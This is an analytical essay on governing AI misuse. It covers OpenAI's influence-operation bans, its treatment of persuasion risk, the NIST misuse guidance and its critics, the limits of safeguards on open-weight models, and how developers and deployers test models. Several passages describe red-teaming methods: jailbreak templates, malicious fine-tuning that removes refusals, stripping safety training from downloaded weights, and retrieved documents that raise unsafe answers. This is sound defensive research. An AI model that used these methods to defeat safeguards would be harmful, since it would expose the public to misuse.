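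The case also shows how much detection can depend on an operator's carelessness. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russians were using AI to save work, which helped get them caught. A more careful group would have written its internal reports by hand. The reports were also unreliable evidence. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims, and the operators had asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for.

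In the Iranian case, the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to refine the journalists' articles and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. By the time OpenAI banned the operators' accounts, articles were already in circulation, and the bans did nothing about them.

Other operations achieved less. In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful reach beyond the operation's own activity. The news site CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI was not a neutral party, because it was raising money to build data centres. In August the company banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake index of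 national "sovereignty" (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*).

Nobody knows how many malicious operations OpenAI missed, so these reports can't show what share it catches. More bans could mean better detection or more misuse. OpenAI also doesn't always disclose the scale of the operations it finds. CNA notes that it did not say how many accounts were involved in the October 2026 cases.

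Two cases suggest how much of an operation OpenAI may be unable to see. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a Chinese operation against critics of the government. It had evidence of only one ChatGPT account, but according to CyberScoop the operation appeared to involve hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and AI models run locally in China. OpenAI learned about the rest because the user uploaded reports on the work. OpenAI's earlier report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after OpenAI disrupted it and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

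OpenAI could estimate its detection rate by hiring testers to pose as propagandists and counting how many its investigators find. Its framework would call for a measurement like this if persuasion were still a tracked risk.

### The critics

Several specialists told Goldman and Kahn that removing persuasion was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against manipulated media, said models were becoming more persuasive just as OpenAI downgraded the risk. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw a possible pattern of companies lowering the priority of a risk as their systems approach it. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion might be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI or people living under authoritarian governments. A single grade for a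 model would not capture those differences, which is also a reason to test particular products with the people who use them.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the purpose of the fifth criterion, because people can deal with some harms after they start. But he thinks strong persuasion could prevent this, since people a model has persuaded may not want to undo the result. He adds that society could not be expected to cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that a company should measure a risk long before it becomes serious. His argument is strongest for models far more persuasive than those of 2025, but it also supports testing earlier ones, because without regular measurements OpenAI might not know that a model was approaching that level.

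But an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle propaganda. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasive models can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

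### Testing AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since measured persuasion directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They first released the paper in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and that funded the study. The models included OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so outsiders were testing the persuasiveness of OpenAI's models after the company had stopped tracking it.

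In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was human. Afterwards they rated the position again. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The top performers among them could win £1,000.

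| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control (points) | Additional change achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. In comparisons within each experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater.

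That result suggests the AI's advantage comes from how much information it provides. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

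The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, nor any effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people would spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a stranger outside a survey.

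### Does the study undermine OpenAI's reasons?

The study weakens the claim that nobody can measure persuasion. Its main experiments took about seven months, too long to repeat for every release, but the link between claims and persuasion suggests a quicker check. A developer could count the checkable claims a new model makes in simulated conversations and run a full trial only when the number jumps. This would still not meet OpenAI's second criterion, that the test track the potential for severe harm, because a change of opinion on a policy question is far from severe harm.

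On the fourth criterion, the study supports the critics. A campaign in 2021 could hire good persuaders, but it could not have thousands of conversations at once, each more persuasive than a champion debater's, for the price of running a model. A campaign using a model would still need to reach people and keep their attention.

The fading effect fits OpenAI's view that people can recover from persuasion. Elections are an exception, because voters decide on a fixed day and the result stands for years. A change of opinion that lasts a week could be enough to decide a close election. The experiments didn't measure votes or come near the framework's definition of severe harm, so they show a strong capability but not that persuasion meets all five criteria.

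The finding that the models were more persuasive than both ordinary people and professionals would have mattered more under OpenAI's 2023 scheme. That scheme defined medium risk by the persuasiveness of ordinary people and high risk by the power of a "country-wide change agent." It had no level in between, so it is unclear whether the models would have counted as high risk. If OpenAI had graded a model high with its safeguards on, its own rule would have stopped the release.

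### Manipulation returns under another name

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework brings persuasion back as a risk. It lists harmful manipulation, which it defines to include influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI wrote the document to meet the requirements of frontier AI laws, including the EU's code of practice, which requires developers to address the risk of harmful manipulation. The framework sets its threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is much lower than the threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

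OpenAI says it is in the early stages of developing an approach to the new category, manipulation, while it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks. It defines three levels of capability for each of those risks but none for manipulation, so no manipulation test result would clearly delay a release. It also repeats its 2025 position that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than testing the model beforehand.

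That position is defensible for influence operations, because OpenAI can look for the accounts of the people running them. Monitoring is less suited to a chatbot that gives honest users false information about politics, because there is no account to ban. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of the models they tested were far less accurate than the human persuaders. A developer could find that fault by checking a model's claims before release.

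## Misuse guidance from the US standards institute and open-weight models

For persuasion, OpenAI kept its usage rules and monitoring but dropped the requirement to test models before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that publishes voluntary technical standards, puts testing first in its guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then a new office inside NIST, produced the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), under President Biden's 2023 executive order.

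The draft covers only deliberate misuse that endangers the public, such as developing chemical or biological weapons, attacking computer systems, or making sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. It would not help a hospital whose AI scribe confuses two drug names, for example. The institute left out bias, discrimination and hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact, and referred readers to other guidance on them.

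The institute expected developers to do a lot of assessment even for misuse alone. This assessment matters most for open-weight models, because most usage-level measures stop working once people have downloaded the weights.

### What developers should do before and after release

Suppose a developer is planning a model that will write software better than its last one. Before training it, the developer draws up threat profiles, each naming a malicious actor, a task the actor might use the model for, and the capabilities the task needs. One profile might describe a criminal gang looking for an unknown flaw in a hospital's network. The developer estimates how often such gangs might try, how much harm they could do, and how much the model would help them compared with the tools they already have. It forecasts the new model's capabilities from those of existing models. It then decides what level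 of risk it will not accept and plans its safeguards accordingly.

Once the model exists, the developer measures what it can do. The institute suggests starting with quick automated tests that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably can't do the real task either. If the model passes or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to slower, more realistic tests. Testers should give the model the tools and extra tuning that an attacker would give it, or allow for the difference when they interpret the results. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. The institute wanted this team to be outside experts with no stake in a reassuring result.

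The developer should release the model only if the remaining risk is within its limit. The institute also suggests leaving a margin, since attackers keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release.

After release, the developer should monitor use, respond to incidents and publish its methods and results. It should promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. It should also keep testing its own monitoring, for example with a red team. These tests would give the detection rate missing from OpenAI's reports on influence operations.

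These steps show why a developer can't easily concentrate on misuse and leave assessment to others. The institute wanted safeguards in proportion to the risk, and a developer can't judge that risk without measuring the model's capabilities. A developer that doesn't know whether its model can find unknown flaws in software can't tell how closely to watch a stranger who asks the model to examine a network, or which features to reserve for customers whose identities it has checked.

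The guidance therefore conflicts with the strict reading of the proposal and fits the looser one better, which lets developers keep the tests that help prevent misuse. But the institute also wrote that actors across a model's life should manage the remaining risks, so developers share that responsibility with downstream companies.

### Why the institute addressed developers

In the first draft, the institute reasoned that a model's initial developer has the most influence over the model's capabilities, its safeguards and how other people get access to it. It said that a partner who shares that influence, such as a cloud company, takes on more responsibility. Of downstream companies, independent evaluators and government agencies, it said only that they mattered but were not its focus.

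The institute acknowledged that developers could learn little from their tests. Someone planning an attack may need equipment, materials and a way to deliver the weapon, so a high score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that real harm is likely. Developers may lack experts in weapons, and some relevant information is secret. Some realistic tests, such as making a volatile substance, would be dangerous or unethical. The institute also accepted that misuse risk depends on more than the model, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the phishing email. It still wanted developers to measure capabilities, because those are the part of the risk that developers can observe.

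### The complaint that developers had too much to do

Three organisations objected to the focus on developers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank that favours free markets, said in *NIST AI Guidelines Misplace Responsibility For Managing Risks* that even national security agencies struggle to profile attackers and estimate how often they will strike, and that repeating this work for every version of a model could slow development considerably. CEI thought that different actors were suited to managing different risks, and that legal liability after the harm might sometimes give the best incentives. It also doubted the guidance would stay voluntary, since a California bill, SB 1047, already referred to NIST standards.

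The draft partly addressed the objection about cost. A developer could compare a new model with an existing one whose misuse risks were known. If the two performed similarly across a broad range of tests, the existing model's results might be enough to assess the new one.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, argued that the same technical task carries different risks in different settings. Summarising a restaurant's lunch menu is less risky than summarising threats from a terrorist organisation. A developer can't foresee every use, so the firm that chooses the use is often better able to reduce the risk.

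That argument is a good one for failures in ordinary use, where a wrong summary does more harm in one setting than in the other. It is weaker for misuse, which was the subject of the draft. An honest firm that summarises terrorist threats can assess its own product, but a terrorist who builds something on the same model won't, and if he runs the model himself, no honest downstream company is involved that could assess it instead.

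The AI Alliance also supported testing by developers. It wanted NIST to recommend that developers of open models identify the most significant misuse risks, red-team the model and fine-tune it (train it further) before release. It objected mainly to duties that continue after release.

The software trade body SIIA made more practical objections, which Abbate and Lekas summarised in *Why the NIST AISI Guidance on Managing Misuse Risk Could Benefit From Refinements*. SIIA wanted the institute to label as "aspirational" any practice that depended on research nobody had yet done. It also wanted a larger role for deployers and for the firms between them and the developer. It warned that detailed public descriptions of a model's safeguards could show attackers how to get round them. This risk limits how far downstream companies can rely on published evidence, since details useful to a hospital's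 supplier may also help an attacker.

The Center for Data Innovation took a position between these critics and the institute. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the center asked the institute to distinguish predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. Developers could reasonably test for the first kind themselves but would need help from downstream companies with the second.

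### Supporters who wanted more

Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024) supported the draft. It agreed that developers are not the best placed to reduce every risk, and asked for similar guidance for other actors and for harms other than misuse. But it also called for developers to do more. Only three of 14 major developers in a May 2024 survey had run tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. The response asked the institute to spell out what a developer must publish, including prompts and settings, for others to repeat a test.

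The Stanford researchers also wanted developers to treat a test score as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. One study they cited found that changing only the format of a prompt could alter a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A tester who uses the wrong format might conclude that a model lacks an ability that an attacker later finds. People also discover better ways of using a model after its release, so the researchers recommended repeating the assessment periodically.

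In a joint comment, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society objected to the exclusion of bias and hallucination because malicious people can exploit both, for instance to spread convincing falsehoods or harass a minority. They also wanted developers to tell downstream companies how easily a model's safeguards break. Research had shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data look harmless. A software firm that retrains a model on medical consultations could therefore unknowingly make it more willing to help a poisoner.

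CDT and Data & Society also explained in their comments why a developer's test results may not apply to a product. A developer might measure how readily a model agrees with its users, as a sign that it could manipulate them. That measure matters for a chatbot that discusses politics but hardly at all for an app that sets reminders. The two groups wanted developers to say where their tests might not apply and to give deployers tools for running their own. They cited Meta and Google as good examples because both had published safety guides and tools with their open-weight models.

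Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, wanted firmer rules for the most capable models. Their comments, written in a personal capacity and given the same title as the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, recommended that developers rely less on risk thresholds and more on capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. An invented example is a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills a thousand people. No developer can reliably tell whether its model exceeds such a limit. A capability threshold refers to something testable, such as whether beginners using the model complete more of a set of laboratory tasks than beginners using only the internet. If those with the model do better, the developer must have adequate safeguards in place before release.

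Schuett and colleagues would use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to adopt a safety framework, a company policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and to write a safety case before each release. They proposed 10²⁶ training operations as a rough dividing line, with lighter duties for models below it. They estimated that at least 180 publicly released models met the size criterion in the executive order, and thought that few, if any, posed serious risks at the time. If they were right, applying every practice to every large model would have wasted much of the effort, which partly supports CEI's complaint.

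### The second draft and its status

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a revised version of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts had commented on the first version. The institute added appendices on testing methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks. It put more weight on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow, and adapted the guidance so that developers of open models could use it.

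The guidance also listed what others in the supply chain can do. Downstream companies should treat the developer's information as a starting point, then manage the misuse risks that arise from their own design and chosen use. Websites that host models can set terms of service and look for signs of misuse. Cloud companies can protect the weights from theft, and the public can report incidents.

Several changes in the second draft resemble what critics had suggested. It lists the prompts, settings and other details that a developer should record so that others can repeat a test, much as the Stanford researchers had asked. The first draft told developers to set an unacceptable level of risk. The second tells them to match safeguards to the capabilities they expect, which is closer to what Schuett and colleagues wanted. The institute also added "if necessary" to the title of the objective on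 protecting a model from theft, a condition the first draft had set less prominently. The condition matters for open models because anyone can download them without stealing them. The AI Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

Developers remained the main audience. The institute's new reasons for this were that developers know the most about a model's design and that measures they take early can reduce risk in every application built on it. It kept the tests before release and still excluded accidental harm.

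President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance five days after the second draft came out. NIST still accepted comments until 15 March 2025. Its announcement, last updated in February 2025, calls the text a draft and gives no date for a final version. In June 2025, the government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### What still works after a download

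A user who downloads the weights can run the model on a private machine, and this affects each usage-level measure.

| Measure | Model on the developer's servers | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | The developer can enforce them by closing accounts | They still apply as licence terms, but the developer seldom learns of a breach |
| Identity checks | The developer can check every customer | It can check the first person to download, but not those who receive copies |
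| Monitoring | The developer can see requests and answers | It sees nothing that happens on a private machine |
| Account bans | The user loses access | The user keeps the copy |
| Limited access to risky features | The developer can reserve them for approved users | Every capability in the weights is available |
| Withdrawal of the model | The developer can switch it off | Existing copies keep working |

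Usage rules keep more of their effect than other safeguards after a model's weights are released, because honest companies follow licences. The rules can also shift costs to licensees. Meta's Llama licence, for example, makes them cover certain claims against Meta. But usage rules do little to stop someone who intends to break them and works in private.

A company that runs an open-weight model for others on its own servers can still monitor traffic and close accounts, and the developer can ask it to share what it finds. A software firm that builds a scribe on an open-weight model can monitor how its hospitals use it in the same way. Websites that host models can remove versions modified for abuse. But a person planning serious misuse can avoid all of these safeguards by downloading the model and running it themselves.

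Safeguards inside the model are also easier to defeat when users have the weights. Schuett and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers with that access removed a model's safety training. A filter that checks requests before they reach the model is weaker still, because users running the model themselves can leave it out.

The institute suggested releasing a model in stages. A developer could first offer the model from its own servers, where every measure in the table works, and publish the weights only after seeing how people use it. This gives the developer evidence about misuse while it can still withhold the weights. An attacker can wait for the weights, however, so a staged release doesn't prevent misuse after they are published.

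A developer that wants to prevent serious misuse of an open-weight model has to take most of its precautions before publication. It can filter the training data, make the safety training harder to remove, or decide not to publish. It needs to know what the model can do before it can choose among these options. The proposal's two halves therefore conflict most sharply for open-weight models, because a developer that gave up assessment could do little to prevent misuse.

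### Marginal risk

Whether a developer should publish depends partly on what attackers can already do. Marginal risk expresses this as a difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose a gang has a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital network with existing tools and a 12% chance with a new open-weight model. The model adds two percentage points. A developer that reported only the 12% would attribute to the model a risk that mostly existed without it.

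*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing how much open models add to the risk of misuse. The assessor identifies a threat, then asks how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The assessor then gathers evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that many had skipped steps, often by failing to compare the model with what people could already do.

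They applied the procedure to two threats. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws. For intimate images made without consent, they judged the marginal risk to be substantial, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce and victims had few good defences.

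These findings are about the models of early 2024. The finding on cyberattacks in particular can't settle whether to publish a much more capable model, and by May 2026 Kapoor himself, writing with Narayanan, accepted that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The procedure remains more useful than the results because an assessor can repeat it for each new model.

The AI Alliance accused NIST of neglecting marginal risk in its first draft. This was only partly fair, because NIST had already asked developers to compare a model's help with that of "other machine learning models and digital tools". NIST applied the idea of marginal risk throughout the second draft.

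Small increases in risk can add up. In the invented example, if five releases each add two percentage points to the gang's chance of success, the chance doubles from 10% to 20%, though each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of two points. A developer that uses marginal risk therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as a capability threshold, that doesn't rise with each release.

A closed model may be as capable as a new open one, but its developer can monitor and ban users. Treating the two as equivalent would understate what the open model's release adds for an attacker, who could use it unobserved.

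The commenters on NIST's draft also disagreed about who must produce evidence about a model's risk. The Stanford researchers wanted the institute to state that its advice should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk", which favours publication when the risk is unknown. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to assess highly capable models more extensively before publishing their weights, and not to publish any model more capable than all existing ones. Because publication is irreversible, their rule is more cautious, but it would also delay the benefits of the best open models. Under either rule, someone has to assess the model. If the developer doesn't, the Stanford rule could lead to publication simply because no one looked for evidence.

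### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. The company could not rely on monitoring or bans, so its researchers tried to find out before the release what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

The team trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on hacking exercises in which it had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They also trained it to stop refusing. This follows the NIST draft's advice to test what an attacker could achieve with the weights and other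 tools, and goes well beyond checking how the published model behaves.

The altered model performed worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, its threshold for serious risk. It might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models, but it did not add substantially. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the models.

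The comparison with other open-weight models estimates marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what an attacker could already download. Used alone, this comparison would have allowed the capability limit to rise with each competitor's release, so small increases could have accumulated. The comparison with o3 leaves out the attacker's alternatives, but it guards against this accumulation by checking the model against a fixed limit.

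This is still OpenAI's assessment of its own model, and its commercial interest in releasing the model could affect how hard its staff look for problems. The assessment also dates from the summer of 2025. Attackers may since have found better ways to tune the same weights, although newer open models may have made gpt-oss less attractive to them. OpenAI can repeat the test, but it could not recall the copies if the result were worse.

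Hospitals and software firms could not easily have done this work for OpenAI. They had no access to the weights before release, and few have the computing power or biologists needed to train a model for the worst case. A downstream company can reject a model it finds dangerous, but others can still use it.

### Duties that open developers cannot meet

The AI Alliance, which supports open models, gave a strong reply to some of these demands when it pointed out that a developer can't withdraw, monitor or moderate a model that other people run on their own machines. To meet such demands, the developer would have to give up open release or get involved in the daily operations of independent businesses. A rule requiring developers to control all downstream use would therefore amount to a ban on open weights, even if that wasn't the intent.

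The institute had partly allowed for this. In the first draft, it told developers to monitor "where possible". For models whose weights are widely available, it suggested that developers look for other signs of malicious activity and use what they learned in later release decisions. The AI Alliance proposed similar measures, including rewards for finding flaws and a way to report harmful outputs. These measures can improve the next model, but users can keep using the old one if they prefer it.

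The reply is a good objection to duties that require control after release, but it doesn't excuse a developer from testing the model beforehand, when it still has the only copy. The AI Alliance itself supported red teaming before release. The developer also chooses to give up control by publishing the weights, and Schuett and colleagues want it to consider alternatives first, such as giving outside researchers access without releasing the weights to everyone.

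Publication has benefits those alternatives may not provide. A hospital can run an open-weight scribe on its own computers, so patients' conversations never leave the building. Independent researchers can examine the weights and find faults the developer missed. The developer can then publish a corrected model, but each hospital has to learn of the fault and replace its copy, and the developer may not know which hospitals to warn.

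## What companies that build on a model can test

NIST addressed its misuse guidance mainly to developers, who have the model first and know the most about it. The case for testing further down the supply chain is stronger for failures in ordinary use, because only the software firm and the hospital have the finished product. Methods for testing it exist, but many downstream companies lack the staff or the information to apply them, and some faults would not show up in any test they could run.

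### The factory-gate fallacy

Some people want safety specialists to work wherever organisations use AI, not only in the laboratories that develop it. They use "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety work ends where a company makes its product. Someone who believes this would think a software firm has nothing left to check once it connects to a well-tested model.

Critics of this belief reply that many accidents come from how the parts of a system interact in use. A scribe doesn't interact with a particular note template, record system and hurried doctor until someone installs it. Working habits also change. A doctor who reads every draft carefully in the first month may only skim them by the sixth, and someone inside the hospital is best placed to notice.

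Other industries already work this way. Airlines have their own safety departments, although Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. In 2011 two US bank regulators told banks to manage the risks of the financial models they use, including models they buy, and to have people who understand a model's limits challenge it. Small banks could do less of this than large ones, but they still had to do some. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, similarly thinks the term "AI safety" treats AI as a whole system when it is only a component, and he wants people to build safe systems instead of waiting for safe AI (Berkman Klein Center, *ai safety category error*, 2026).

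This is an argument for having expertise at both developers and deployers. Aircraft makers still test their aircraft. Critics of the factory-gate belief also concede that deployers could not replace a developer's pre-release tests for risks such as help with biological weapons. For ordinary uses, they think the main shortage is of paid posts rather than capable people. One suggestion is to scale the effort to the number of people a product reaches. A small pilot would need one part-time person with the authority to stop it, while a service that reaches more than a million people a week would need separate teams to run, check and audit it.

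### How a Singapore agency tests its chatbots

*Measuring What Matters* describes how a team at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, tests chatbots built on language models. The team starts from published lists of AI risks and the laws that apply. It then asks how each risk would arise in the product and whether the organisation could accept it. A maker of aircraft parts may worry little about hateful content but a great deal about wrong technical answers, while a company offering a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff check the resulting list for gaps. The team advises against dividing a risk into finer categories unless the organisation would respond to them differently.

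GovTech settled on three categories for its own products: undesirable content, such as hate speech or help with crime; specialised advice; and political content, which could make the public service look partisan. It divided advice into legal, financial and medical so it could leave out tests that don't fit a product. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology has to discuss medical subjects, so it would fail a test that requires it to refuse them, even when it was working as intended.

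The team then writes prompts, each aimed at one risk and worded as a local user might type it, sometimes in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. One asks whether it is all right to take Panadol and an antihistamine together. Harder prompts hide the request in wordplay or put it inside a known jailbreak. The testers send each prompt to the whole application, including its instructions, documents and filters, and look only at the answer. This method, called black-box testing, needs no access to the model's weights, so a software firm can use it with a closed model.

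Judging the answers is harder than collecting them. Automatic filters catch hateful or violent text but miss harmless answers that are wrong for the product. For example, a shop's refund chatbot might reply kindly and sensibly about self-harm when its owner wants it to avoid the subject. GovTech found that using a second language model was the most effective way to decide whether a chatbot had refused to answer. The team advises testers to compare any such model's judgments with human ratings. The safety score is the share of prompts that received a safe answer.

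In a pilot, the team tested two chatbots before their public release, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made by putting the basic prompts into attack templates. The two chatbots responded very differently, and the tests exposed risks early enough for the developers to address them before release. But the team does not publish the scores, say which risks it found or report how much staff time or money the tests took. The pilot shows that a government technology agency can run such tests, but not how much staff time or money a hospital or a small firm would need. GovTech was also developing shared tools for testing and filtering, partly to save each product team the work of setting up its own.

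The team sets no general pass mark, because acceptable risk differs between organisations. It suggests using the first results as a baseline and having people review the failures. A perfect score applies only to the prompts tested. A product with a poor score may still be acceptable if, for instance, its users have to log in, which makes attacks less likely.

The paper warns that testing of this kind could shift the burden of evaluation away from the developers of the most advanced models, and says it should "complement, not replace" their own tests. The framework is also less useful to a hospital because its prompts imitate an ordinary or fairly knowledgeable user who is trying to make a chatbot misbehave, while a hospital mostly needs to know how often a scribe makes mistakes in recording an honest consultation.

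### Testing a scribe

A hospital and its supplier could adapt GovTech's steps to measure such errors. Clinicians would first decide which harms count. They might define a serious error as one that could change a patient's treatment, such as a wrong dose, a missing allergy, an invented diagnosis or an omitted "no". They should write this definition before the test, so that nobody can reclassify an embarrassing error afterwards.

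The test cases should come from real consultations, recorded with consent in the clinics that will use the tool. The hospital needs a random sample to measure how often errors occur, and a separate set of difficult cases, such as those with strong accents, interpreters or hypothetical remarks, to help find faults. Mixing the two would exaggerate the error rate. The testers should run each recording through the whole product, including the template and the link to the record system, and compare the draft with the recording. If they compared it with the doctor's old note instead, they could miss something that both left out.

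The pass mark depends on how many notes the clinicians can check. Suppose they check 300 randomly chosen notes and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

If clinicians check a sample of notes and find no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of notes gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence. For 300 notes, the limit is 1%. If the hospitals using the tool produce 10,000 notes a day, that rate would mean about 100 serious errors a day before any doctor corrects them. The true number may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 100. To lower the limit to one error a day, clinicians would have to check about 30,000 notes and find no serious errors.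 At five minutes a note, that would take 2,500 hours instead of 25.

A pass mark of no serious errors in 300 notes will also sometimes give the wrong answer:

| True rate of serious errors | Errors in 10,000 notes | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 22% |
| 1% | 100 | 5% |

A scribe that makes 50 serious errors a day would pass more than one time in five, and one that makes only 10 would fail about one time in four.

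Monitoring after launch can narrow the uncertainty. If clinicians check 100 random drafts a day for 30 days and find no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate falls to 0.1%, or ten errors a day. The hospital can also count the corrections that doctors make. This takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret, because a lack of corrections could mean that the drafts are accurate or that doctors have stopped reading them.

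### When documents make a product less safe

Research on retrieval, a common way of building on a model, suggests that the developer's test results may not carry over to a software firm's product, so the firm may not be able to save effort by relying on them. A product with retrieval searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the user's question. A scribe, for example, might retrieve a patient's earlier letters.

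In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers much more often with the passages. For Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful passages explain only part of the rise, because the share was still 7.9% when all the passages were safe. In one case, a model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources differs too much from the requests developers use to train models to refuse. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust of the 11 and gave unsafe answers to only 0.7% of questions when the passages were safe.

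A newer experiment only partly confirms this. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open-weight models with passages that contained the harmful answer, passages that were only on the same topic, and passages on unrelated subjects. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a passage contained the harmful answer. With passages that were only on topic, three models returned to roughly the level they showed without retrieval, or below it, while the other two stayed above it. Passages on unrelated subjects produced the fewest unsafe answers. Harmless documents therefore seem to make some models less safe, but not others.

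The results also show why a firm can't choose a model by its published safety score alone. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five models without retrieval, but the least safe when the retrieved passages contained the answer or were on topic.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their test questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. A software firm could face the same obstacle. If it tests its own product by sending a developer's model hundreds of harmful prompts, the developer's monitoring may flag it as an abuser. Strict policing of misuse can therefore hinder downstream assessment, unless developers allow their customers to run such tests.

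### What fine-tuning changes

A firm may also fine-tune a model on its own data, which can weaken the model's refusals even when the data are harmless, as CDT and Data & Society told NIST. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed reasons, including that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer and on a small part of the model's parameters, so later training can easily disturb it.

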